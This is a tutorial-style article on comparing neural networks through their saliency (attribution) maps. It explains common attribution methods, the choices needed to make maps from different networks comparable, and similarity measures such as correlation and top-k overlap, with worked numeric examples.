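# Comparing neural networks by their saliency maps: correlation, representational similarity and model embeddings

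## What a saliency map is and how two networks can be compared by theirs

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is an array that scores each part of an input by its importance to a neural network's output. The map for a photograph has one score per pixel and is usually viewed as a heatmap over the picture, while the map for a sentence has one score per word. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units, called neurons, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the weights) until the outputs fit the examples. An image network can have many millions of weights, and inspecting them one by one explains very little about why the network labeled a particular photograph "dog". People began using saliency maps to explain single predictions like this.

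Saliency maps can also be used to compare networks. Two networks may label photographs equally well while one depends on the animal and the other on the grass behind it. An analyst can give both networks the same photographs and measure how much their maps differ, which gives a number for how differently the two depend on their input. With these numbers for many networks, the analyst can draw a chart in which each network is a point and networks with similar maps lie close together. Song, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps*, built such a "model space" to predict which trained network would be the best starting point for a new task.

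Vision researchers also use "saliency map" to mean a prediction of where people will look in a picture. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) examines the internals of networks that make such predictions. A gaze-prediction map is the output of a specialised network, whereas an attribution map describes a network, whatever its task, and could be computed for a gaze predictor too.

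### How attribution methods compute a map

An attribution method computes a saliency map from a network and an input. The eight methods below are common. In the formulas, y is the output to explain, such as the score for "dog", and xᵢ is one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel.

The absolute gradient is the simplest. The gradient ∂y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which y changes when xᵢ changes slightly, and the map keeps only its size:

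Mᵢ = |∂y/∂xᵢ|

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, based their saliency maps on the linear case. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradients of the network's output with respect to the pixels. For a colour image, they took the largest absolute gradient over the colour channels at each pixel. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass, which is also used in training to adjust the network's weights.

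Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the value itself:

Mᵢ = xᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Unlike the absolute gradient, the product has a sign, and it is always zero where the input is zero.

Both formulas use the gradient at a single point, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although x is the only thing that raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients,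 starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information (for object recognition, a black image), and collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

Mᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output as a function of its input. In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so x receives a score of ½ × 2 = 1, which is the entire change in output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the method from axioms of this kind, and later work derives the same formula from other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts this in the method's favour but points out that each derivation fixes the class of methods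 and the path in advance, so the axioms alone do not determine which method to use.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with a different nuisance, the speckle in gradient maps. It adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages:

Mᵢ = (1/n) × Σ ∂y/∂xᵢ, with each gradient taken at x + noise

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the output and hands it back through the network layer by layer, until every pixel holds a share. If neuron i has activation aᵢ (its numerical response to the input) and feeds neuron j with weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

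Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε × sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ))

Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, and the small number ε prevents division by a number close to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that the result is exactly gradient times input when all activation functions are piecewise linear, the sum includes the biases and ε shrinks to zero. In practice, people use different rules for different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for instance, applies the rule above with ε = 1 to the fully connected layers and a different rule to the convolutional ones. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and two studies that both report LRP maps may have computed different things.

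Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image so that each filter k yields a grid Aᵏ of responses. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients that reach the last convolutional layer. For each filter, average the gradient of y over the grid to get a weight wₖ; the map is the weighted sum of the grids, enlarged to the size of the image:

M = Σₖ wₖAᵏ

In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) keep the negative values, which mark regions that lower the output. They also warn that the maps can be too smooth, since the grids are much coarser than the image.

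LIME needs no access to the inside of the network. As Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, describe the standard version, it cuts the image into patches (superpixels), makes many copies in which random patches give way to a neutral value such as the mean colour, and records the network's output f(z) for each copy z. It then fits a linear model to those outputs by minimising

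Σ π(z) × (f(z) − β₀ − Σₖ βₖzₖ)²

where zₖ is 1 if patch k is intact and 0 if it is not, and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficient βₖ is the score of patch k. The map is only as good as the fit. Re Depaolini and Hasson used up to 150 patches and 1,200 copies per image, and the linear models still accounted for only about 43 to 60 per cent of the variance in their networks' outputs, depending on the network.

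SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, a rule for dividing a joint gain among players. Start from a baseline, switch the input features to their real values one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i enters. The score of i is the average of that change over all orders:

Mᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ (output just after i enters − output just before)

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and an unmanageable number of orders, so practical versions estimate the average.

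These methods can disagree even when nothing is noisy or approximate. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, the smaller value, while the Shapley procedure assigns one half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

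### From one image to a map of networks

Song and colleagues describe their workflow as collecting images, computing maps and estimating distances. Spelled out a little further, the procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a probe set, the common set of inputs on which to explain all the networks. Song and colleagues used about 1,000 images, and these needed no labels.
2. Compute a saliency map for every network and every input, with one attribution method throughout, and bring the maps to a common size.
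3. For each input, measure the dissimilarity between the maps of every pair of networks. A common choice is correlation dissimilarity, one minus the correlation between two maps written as lists of numbers.
4. Combine the results over the probe set, for example by averaging, into one model distance per pair of networks.
5. Embed the networks, that is, place them as points so that the distances between points approximate the model distances.

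Suppose three networks process a photograph of a dog on a lawn in front of a house. A and B both name the main object but have different layers, while C estimates how far each point in the scene is from the camera. A's map has high scores on the dog's head. B's map does too, but also has some on the grass. C's map is strongest along the outline of the house and the line where the lawn meets the wall. If the maps of A and B correlate at 0.6, those of A and C at 0.1 and those of B and C at 0.2, the dissimilarities for this photograph (one minus the correlation) are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. These values vary between photographs, and their averages over the whole probe set might be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. Three points on a flat chart can reproduce these average distances exactly, as a triangle with A and B at the ends of the short side. Twenty networks have 190 pairwise distances, which a flat chart can usually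 only approximate.

Step 2 requires choosing which output to take the gradient of. A has a score for "dog", but C produces an image of distances and has no such score. Song and colleagues treat each network as an encoder, which condenses the image into a compact list of numbers, followed by a decoder, which turns the list into an answer. They compute a map for every number in the list and average the maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly extends the gradient formula from the final output to the activations of an intermediate layer.

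The comparison of A, B and C is a first-order comparison, which matches two networks' maps of the same input pixel by pixel. A second-order comparison first measures, for each network separately, how much its maps differ between every pair of photographs in the probe set. These differences form a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and the two networks' tables are then compared. Suppose the probe set also contains a second dog on a lawn and a parked car. If A and C each produce similar maps for the two dogs and a different map for the car, their tables match, even though A's high scores lie on heads and C's on outlines. A first-order comparison would rate A and C as very different. It is more useful for studying where the scores fall, while a second-order comparison is more useful for studying which inputs a network treats alike.

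The same arithmetic can compare attribution methods if the network is fixed and the method varies. Many studies do this to learn whether methods agree, and often they do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. The choice of method therefore also affects the measured distance between networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson took six standard image networks, trained a small additional part on each to predict how authentic people judge AI-generated pictures, and correlated the maps of different networks. With Grad-CAM, the correlations were moderate. With a method that masks small squares of the image and records the drop in the output, they were near zero on average, except for two networks of the same VGG family, at 0.35. Some of this gap may be technical,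 because Grad-CAM maps are smoother, which by itself can raise a correlation, and because each Grad-CAM map was an average over ten trained copies of a network, while the masking maps came from one copy.

### Why use maps when outputs and activations are available

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) surveys the two usual ways to compare networks, by their outputs (functional similarity) and by the activations of their intermediate layers on the same inputs (representational similarity). Each gives only a partial view, because two networks can be similar in either respect and differ in the other.

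The outputs of two classifiers are easy to compare when they share a list of labels, but a dog classifier and a depth estimator have no such list in common. Every network has activations, but neuron 17 in one network has no natural counterpart in another, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two sets of activations may also differ only by a rotation. Any measure of representational similarity therefore has to specify which transformations to ignore, and Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Raghu and colleagues wanted to ignore every invertible linear transformation, arguing that the next layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, such a measure treats all full-rank representations as equivalent.

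Saliency maps avoid the dispute because they assign scores to parts of the input. The pixel in row 40 and column 60 is the same for every network, whatever its layers or task, so maps can be compared without matching neurons. Maps also show where two networks differ. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, object that most representational measures give a single number without explaining what makes two networks alike or different. Pixel maps only partly solve this problem, since they show where the relevant information is but often not what it is. Two networks can both have high scores on the dog's head while one depends on its shape and the other on the texture of the fur.

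Several methods also produce maps that are closer to outputs than to activations. Sundararajan and colleagues call a method implementation invariant if it always gives the same attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this condition, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad and SHAP to the list. Comparing maps from these methods is therefore a kind of functional comparison. It covers more than the output alone, because it includes how the output responds to changes in the input, but it cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways. LRP depends on how the network is built, except in the special case where it equals gradient times input. Grad-CAM also depends on how the network is built, because it is computed from a particular layer.

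Re Depaolini and Hasson offer some evidence that maps carry information that the other comparisons miss. They trained ten copies of each of their six networks from different random starting points and measured how well the copies agreed. For the five per cent of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores, the overlap between copies (shared area divided by combined area) was at least 0.77 in four of the networks, but 0.41 in DenseNet161 and 0.46 in EfficientNetB3. The other measures did not set these two networks apart. Their copies' predictions correlated at 0.90 and 0.85, against 0.84 to 0.93 for the other networks, and a second-order comparison of activations gave 0.77 and 0.82, also in line with the rest. The finding is less secure than it looks, because the researchers removed unhelpful filters separately for each copy before computing the Grad-CAM maps, and this may have shifted the maps.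 With LIME, moreover, the overlap for DenseNet161 was 0.47, above both VGG networks, and only EfficientNetB3 remained at the bottom, at 0.39.

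## Making the maps of different networks comparable

Re Depaolini and Hasson could explain the same output, the authenticity rating, in all six of their networks. All six also received the same 224 by 224 pixel crop of each image. In most comparisons, the networks have different labels, input sizes and layers. The analyst has to decide how to handle these differences before correlating the maps, and these decisions can change a correlation from +1 to −1.

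### Which output to explain

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities that add up to 1:

y_c = exp(z_c) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

An attribution method can explain either one. Simonyan and colleagues used logits, because the probability of "dog" can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to study one class at a time. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive what the choice does to a gradient. Slightly rearranged, their result is

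∂y_c/∂x = y_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ yᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x)

The probability map is thus the logit map for class c minus an average of the logit maps for all classes, multiplied by y_c. Anything that raises all the logits equally affects the logit map but not the probability map. For example, on an image of four pixels, network A might have logit gradients of (4, 2, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 0, 0) for "cat". Network B is the same, except that it adds six times the brightness of the fourth pixel to both logits. The two networks always give the same probabilities, so their probability maps correlate at 1. Their logit maps for "dog" are (4, 2, 0, 0) and (4, 2, 0, 6), which correlate at 0.13.

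Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could produce such a pair, and they generally favour probabilities for this reason. Implementation invariance applies only to the function the analyst explains, so it doesn't guarantee matching maps for the logits of A and B, which differ even though the probabilities are the same. The extra term in B can still be a real difference for someone who wants to know how to make the image more typical of the class. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) interprets a logit as an unnormalised log-density, so that its gradient gives this information.

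The gradients of probabilities shrink as the network becomes certain. With two classes, the formula reduces to y₁y₂ × (∂z₁/∂x − ∂z₂/∂x). The factor y₁y₂ is 0.24 when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, but about 0.01 at 0.99. Scaling a whole map by such a factor doesn't change its correlation with other maps, so the shrinkage matters mainly when the numbers become too small for the computer to represent or when the analyst averages several maps. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for Grad-CAM, which is prone to this problem, and probabilities for integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found roughly the opposite. Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities and integration methods did better with logits, while results for plain gradients fluctuated. There is no settled rule, so it is sensible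 to run a comparison with both logits and probabilities.

The logarithm of the probability is a third option. Its gradient is the bracket in the formula without the factor y_c, so using it doesn't change the correlation for a single gradient or Grad-CAM map. It can change the correlation for methods that collect gradients along a path, because y_c changes along the path. In Lerma and Lucas's examples, the Grad-CAM maps looked almost the same, but those of a path-based variant did not.

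The analyst must also choose which class to explain. Simonyan and colleagues explained the network's top prediction, which suits a single network but can distort a comparison of two. Suppose two nearly identical networks distinguish dogs from cats, and for one photograph the first gives "dog" a probability of 0.51 and the second 0.49. Within each network, the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" add up to 1, so the gradient for "cat" is the negative of the gradient for "dog". The maps therefore correlate at nearly −1 if the analyst explains each network's own prediction, but at nearly +1 if the analyst explains "dog" in both. With a thousand classes the effect is less extreme, but the correlation still depends partly on which class each network ranks first, as well as on what the network responds to.

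Explaining the same class in both networks avoids this. If the probe set has labels, the true class is the obvious choice. Lerma and Lucas show that the gradient of the usual training loss is the gradient of the true class's probability divided by −y_c, so the true class's map also shows which pixels affect the loss. When a network gives the true class a very low probability, however, its map explains an answer that the network did not give. Using only images that both networks classify correctly solves this but discards many of the images on which they differ most. It is better to keep all the images and report the correlations separately for images on which the networks' predictions agree and disagree. Maps of each network's own prediction are still the right choice for studying how explanations would differ for users of the two networks.

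Networks with different tasks have no classes in common, so Song and colleagues average the maps over the units of the encoder's output. They report that one forward and backward pass is enough to compute this average. This is true for gradient times input, because the average of the units' gradients is the gradient of their average, but not for the absolute gradient. If two units have gradients of 3 and −3 at some pixel, the average absolute gradient is 3, but a single pass through the averaged output gives 0. Anyone repeating the comparison has to know which of these two quantities the code computed.

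Another way is to define a common score. Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, compared the image network CLIP with versions retrained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. For each network, they trained a decoder to predict the network's internal description of a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it. The score was the similarity between this prediction and the actual description, and the map recorded how much the score dropped when they masked each part of the picture. The top one per cent of pixels in standard CLIP's map had an overlap below 0.1 with the top one per cent in each retrained version's map. But each network had its own decoder, so some of the difference between the maps may come from the decoders.

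### Resolution, layers and crops

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet50 outputs a 7 by 7 grid. Enlarging a Grad-CAM map from this layer to the size of the image produces 50,176 numbers, but they come from only 49 values, each spread over about 32 by 32 pixels. A significance test that counts every pixel as an independent observation will therefore greatly overstate the significance of a correlation. Correlations between unrelated lists of 49 independent values have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a correlation of 0.2 on a single image could easily arise by chance. With 50,176 independent values, the standard deviation would be only 0.004.

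The coarse grid also limits how well a Grad-CAM map can match a map of pixel gradients. If the enlarged Grad-CAM map is constant within each cell, it can match only the differences between the gradient map's cell averages. If these differences account for a fraction s of the gradient map's variance, the correlation between the two maps cannot exceed √s. For s = 0.1, the correlation is at most 0.32, even if the Grad-CAM map matches every cell average exactly.

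It is better to reduce the finer map to the 7 by 7 grid by averaging the pixel scores in each cell, and then correlate the 49 pairs of values. Vision transformers divide the image into patches, which are easy to group into these cells. The three in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) use patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 14 by 14 patches per image, so each cell covers exactly four patches. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reduces transformer maps to a 16 by 16 grid or to 256 superpixels before correlating them. Unlike grid cells, superpixels follow the edges of objects, and they can be the same for every network because they depend only on the image.

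A coarse grid can hide differences between networks, such as one depending on a dog's eye and another on its nose, but it can also reveal them. Bok and colleagues measured how widely the scores in each map were spread. At the level of single pixels, the spread was close to the maximum for all their networks. When they kept only the highest score in each block of pixels and made the blocks larger, the spread decreased for the retrained versions of CLIP but stayed about the same for the standard version. Whether the networks appeared to differ therefore depended on the resolution.

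Resolution may also explain part of the pattern in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), where Grad-CAM maps were the most similar between an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet121 network and SmoothGrad maps were among the least similar. The two methods also use different layers, which could contribute to the pattern. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) computed gradient maps at successive layers of one network. The maps became smoother with depth because their grids got smaller, and at the last convolutional layer the high scores spread well beyond the object. Comparing a late layer of one network with a middle layer of another would therefore create a difference unrelated to what the networks learned.

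Even when the same attribution method is used on two networks, their maps may differ because the method works better on one of them. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ranked 17 methods on convolutional networks and transformers. On transformers, Grad-CAM often gave an empty map, so they used absolute values there, and they also used a different LRP rule. For most methods, the rank changed little between the two kinds of network. The exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family, the methods they had adapted, so their results cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the adaptation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), with 13 methods and eight networks, found that rankings depended more strongly on architecture and did not reliably carry over from convolutional networks to transformers.

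Cropping causes a simpler problem. Re Depaolini and Hasson shrank each image to 256 by 256 pixels and kept the central 224 by 224, which removes 23 per cent of the area. If another network receives the whole image shrunk to 224 by 224, the two maps have the same size, but the same position in them no longer means the same point in the photograph. The maps are aligned in the centre and up to 14 pixels apart at the edges of the crop. That is less than half a Grad-CAM cell, but it can remove most of the correlation between maps of pixel gradients. Song and colleagues avoid this by undoing each network's resizing and cropping on its map, so that all the maps use the coordinates of the original image. The border that a crop removed has no scores, and filling it with zeros would mark it as unimportant, so the correlation should cover only the area that both networks received. Simonyan and colleagues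 averaged maps over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, and such maps need to be shifted and flipped back before averaging.

### Colour channels and sign

A colour image has three gradients per pixel, for red, green and blue. *There and Back Again* (2020) describes several ways to combine such values into one score, including their sum, their largest absolute value and their norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For gradients of 3, −3 and 0, these methods give 0, 3 and 4.2. The sum is the effect of brightening all three channels equally, so it misses a network's sensitivity to the contrast between red and green. The largest absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues use, captures this sensitivity. The sum is preferable for integrated gradients because the scores then still add up to the change in output. Song and colleagues keep the channels separate, so their similarity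 measure also depends on whether two networks use the same colours.

The sign matters in the same way across pixels. The maps (3, −3, 0, 0) and (−3, 3, 0, 0) both have a mean of zero. The products of their entries add up to −18 and the squares of each map's entries add up to 18, so the correlation is −18/18 = −1. With absolute values, both maps become (3, 3, 0, 0) and the correlation is +1. Klein and colleagues keep only positive scores because some of their methods produce no others. That would leave (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0), with a correlation of −0.33.

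Signed values are better when both maps explain the same output and the question is whether the networks use the evidence in the same direction. If snow raises the score for "wolf" in one network and lowers it in the other, absolute values would hide the difference. Absolute values are appropriate when the question is only which parts of the image matter, or when the sign is arbitrary. For example, two networks may each have an internal unit that encodes distance, but one unit has a high value for distant objects and the other for nearby objects.

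Absolute values can also make networks look more alike than they are. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output, and correlated the ranks of the saliency scores before and after. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The correlation between the absolute scores remained noticeably higher, because both methods multiply by the input, which did not change. When a method's signs are meaningful, an analyst should therefore report the signed result as well.

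### Scaling

Pearson correlation, the usual kind, does not change when the analyst adds a constant to a map or multiplies it by a positive number, and the numbers may differ between the two maps. Dividing by the maximum, stretching the scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation therefore all leave it unchanged. Steps that treat high and low scores differently do not, as two small maps show:

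| Step applied to both maps | First map | Second map | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 3, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1, 3) | 0.85 |
| Divide by the maximum | (1, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | (1, 0, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.85 |
| Square | (100, 9, 1, 0) | (100, 0, 1, 9) | 0.99 |
| Clip at 3 | (3, 3, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1, 3) | −0.33 |
| Threshold: 1 if above 2, otherwise 0 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |

The maps share one very high score and differ elsewhere. Squaring gives the shared score more weight, and clipping or thresholding gives it less. Plotting software often clips maps to make the pictures easier to read, so correlations should use the original scores rather than the saved pictures.

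A rescaling that does not change correlations can still distort the result of a later step. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) divides each map by its largest absolute value, which keeps zero at zero, so (4, 0, −2) becomes (1, 0, −0.5). Stretching the same map to run from −1 to 1 gives (1, −0.33, −1). Both versions have the same correlation with any other map, but if the analyst then takes absolute values, the stretched version makes the third pixel as important as the first.

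Scale also matters when the analyst averages maps before correlating them, for instance over several copies of a network, because the map with the largest values dominates the average. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) reports this problem when averaging maps from different methods. Rescaling each map to a fixed range helped less than dividing it by its norm or standard deviation, because the rescaling depends on only two values, the minimum and the maximum.

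### Settings to report

To repeat a comparison, another analyst needs the following:

- The explained output: logit, probability or log-probability, for which class, and what happened when the predictions differed. For an internal layer, its name and how the maps of its units were combined.
- The attribution method with its parameters. Klein and colleagues ran LIME with 10 altered copies of each image and Re Depaolini and Hasson with 1,200, so the name alone says little.
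- For each architecture, the Grad-CAM layer, the LRP rules and any changes to the network or the method.
- The resizing and cropping of the images, and the area over which the maps were correlated.
- The grid on which the comparison took place, and the method of enlarging or reducing maps to fit it.
- The treatment of colour channels and signs, and whether absolute values came before or after any averaging.
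- Any clipping, thresholding or squaring, and any scaling before maps were averaged.
- The numerical precision and the number of maps left out. Klein and colleagues found that storing maps in 32 bits instead of 64 turned some of them into all zeros, and a constant map has no correlation with anything.

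## Correlation and other measures of how much two maps differ

When two maps explain comparable outputs on the same grid, the analyst still has to choose a measure of how much they differ. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists more than a dozen. Two small maps show how far these measures can disagree:

a = (0, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0)

b = (0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 1)

Each map is a row of six pixels with one peak, and the peak in b is one pixel to the right of the peak in a. An analyst could reasonably call the maps almost identical, or quite different because their highest scores are on different pixels. Most of the measures below are similarities, and subtracting them from 1 gives a dissimilarity.

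### Pearson correlation and cosine similarity

Pearson correlation compares how far each pixel lies above or below the mean of its own map:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²)

The means ā and b̄ are both 1. The deviations from the mean are (−1, −1, 0, 3, 0, −1) for a and (−1, −1, −1, 0, 3, 0) for b. Their products add up to 2 and the squares in each map add up to 12, so r is 2/12, or 0.17. The peaks contribute nothing, because each map is at its mean where the other has its peak. The whole correlation comes from the two pixels on the left, which are blank in both maps.

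A correlation of 1 means that multiplying one map by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. A correlation of 0 means that the maps have no linear relation, and −1 means that one is an inverted copy of the other. The square of the correlation, r², is the share of one map's variance that a linear function of the other accounts for. In the example, this share is only 3 per cent.

Rescaling a map or adding a constant to it doesn't change r, so r can be used to compare networks with large and small gradients directly. For example, doubling all of a network's logits doubles its logit gradients but changes neither its ranking of the classes nor r.

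Cosine similarity has the same formula without the means:

cos = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

The products of a and b add up to 8 and the squares in each map add up to 18, which gives a cosine of 8/18, or 0.44. This is higher than r because pixels 4 and 5, where both maps have scores above zero, now raise it. Blank pixels have no effect on the cosine, but they do change the Pearson correlation. Adding another 94 of them to both maps raises r from 0.17 to 0.43, which is one of several reasons why sparse maps need special care.

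Multiplying a map by a positive number does not change the cosine, but adding a constant does. That second property is useful when zero has a meaning, as in integrated gradients, where a score of zero means that the pixel contributed nothing to the change in output. But the cosine tends to be high for any two maps with only positive scores. Two unrelated maps of random scores between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75 and a Pearson correlation of about zero.

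*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) rejects the cosine for a different reason: random vectors with many entries are almost orthogonal, so their cosine is close to zero. This is true if positive and negative entries balance out, but Pearson correlation is then close to zero as well, as it should be for unrelated maps. The more serious problem is that unrelated maps with only positive entries have a high cosine.

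### Spearman and Kendall correlation

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The lowest score in a map has rank 1, and tied scores share the average of their ranks. For the example, this gives

ranks of a = (2, 2, 4.5, 6, 4.5, 2)

ranks of b = (2, 2, 2, 4.5, 6, 4.5)

and a correlation of 6.5/15, or 0.43. The score of 4 is four times its neighbour's score but only one and a half ranks higher. Ranking therefore flattens the peaks, and their misalignment costs less than it does with Pearson correlation.

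Spearman correlation stays the same under any change that keeps the order of the scores, such as taking logarithms of positive scores. This helps when two maps have different contrast or when one extreme pixel would otherwise dominate the result. In the earlier scaling example, squaring the maps (10, 3, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1, 3) raised their Pearson correlation from 0.85 to 0.99, but their Spearman correlation is 0.20 before and after. It is low because the maps disagree about the order of the three smaller scores, which have little effect on Pearson correlation next to the 10.

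Kendall correlation counts pairs of pixels. A pair is concordant if both maps have the higher score on the same pixel and discordant if they have it on different pixels:

τ = (C − D) / √((N − Tₐ)(N − T_b))

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, N is the total number of pairs, and Tₐ and T_b are the numbers of tied pairs in each map. The example has 15 pairs, of which 6 are concordant and 2 are discordant, and each map has 4 ties, so τ is 4/11, or 0.36. The same changes to a map leave both τ and Spearman correlation unchanged, but τ is easier to interpret because, without ties, a τ of 0.36 would mean that the maps agree on the order of 68 per cent of the pairs.

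Some researchers use the distances on which these correlations are based. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) uses the number of discordant pairs, which is 2 in the example, and Spearman's footrule, the sum of the absolute differences in rank, which is 8.

All the rank-based measures give the order of unimportant pixels as much weight as the order of important ones. If the object takes up a tenth of the image, about 81 per cent of pixel pairs consist of two background pixels, whose order may be mostly noise.

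### Overlap of the highest scores

Instead of comparing all the scores, an analyst can select the k highest in each map and compare the two sets of pixels, A and B:

top-k overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Jaccard index = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union in computer vision, is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025) uses the Dice coefficient to compare activation maps with human annotations. The Dice coefficient equals the top-k overlap when both sets have k pixels.

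For k = 1 the sets are pixel 4 in a and pixel 5 in b, so the overlap is zero. For k = 3 they are pixels 3 to 5 and pixels 4 to 6, with an overlap of 2/3 and a Jaccard index of 1/2. For k = 2 the overlap is 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on how the software breaks ties, because each map has two pixels tied for second place. LIME maps are particularly prone to such ties, since all the pixels of a patch have the same score.

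These measures depend only on which pixels are in the top k, so they don't change if the scores change but keep their order, or if scores are rearranged within the top k or below it. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) adds stricter versions, partly because practitioners said they consider two explanations to disagree if the same top features come in a different order. Rank agreement counts only the shared features with the same rank, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. The overlap of 2/3 for k = 3 stays the same with the sign condition but falls to zero with the rank condition, because pixels 4 and 5 trade places. Rank-biased overlap averages the overlaps for increasing k and gives the most weight to the top of the list, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a single k.

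The Jaccard index expected by chance depends on k. Two unrelated selections of 20 per cent of the pixels share on average 4 per cent of all pixels and together cover 36 per cent, which gives an index of about 0.11. For selections of 5 per cent, the expected index is about 0.03.

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, used the top 20 per cent of each map to compare five image networks with compressed copies that store each weight in 8 or 4 bits. The LIME maps of EfficientNet-B0 and its 8-bit copy had a Jaccard index of 0.14, barely above chance. This does not necessarily mean that compression changed what the network depends on, because LIME maps of the same network and image can differ when only the random seed changes. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, obtained an index below 0.4 for two such maps.

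### Structural similarity and gradient histograms

Shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would not change any of the measures so far. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to assess the quality of digital images, does depend on which pixels are neighbours, because it compares the maps within small windows. For one window, the formula is

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐb + C₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂))

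where μₐ and μ_b are the mean scores, σₐ² and σ_b² the variances, σₐb the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The result for the whole map is the average over all windows.

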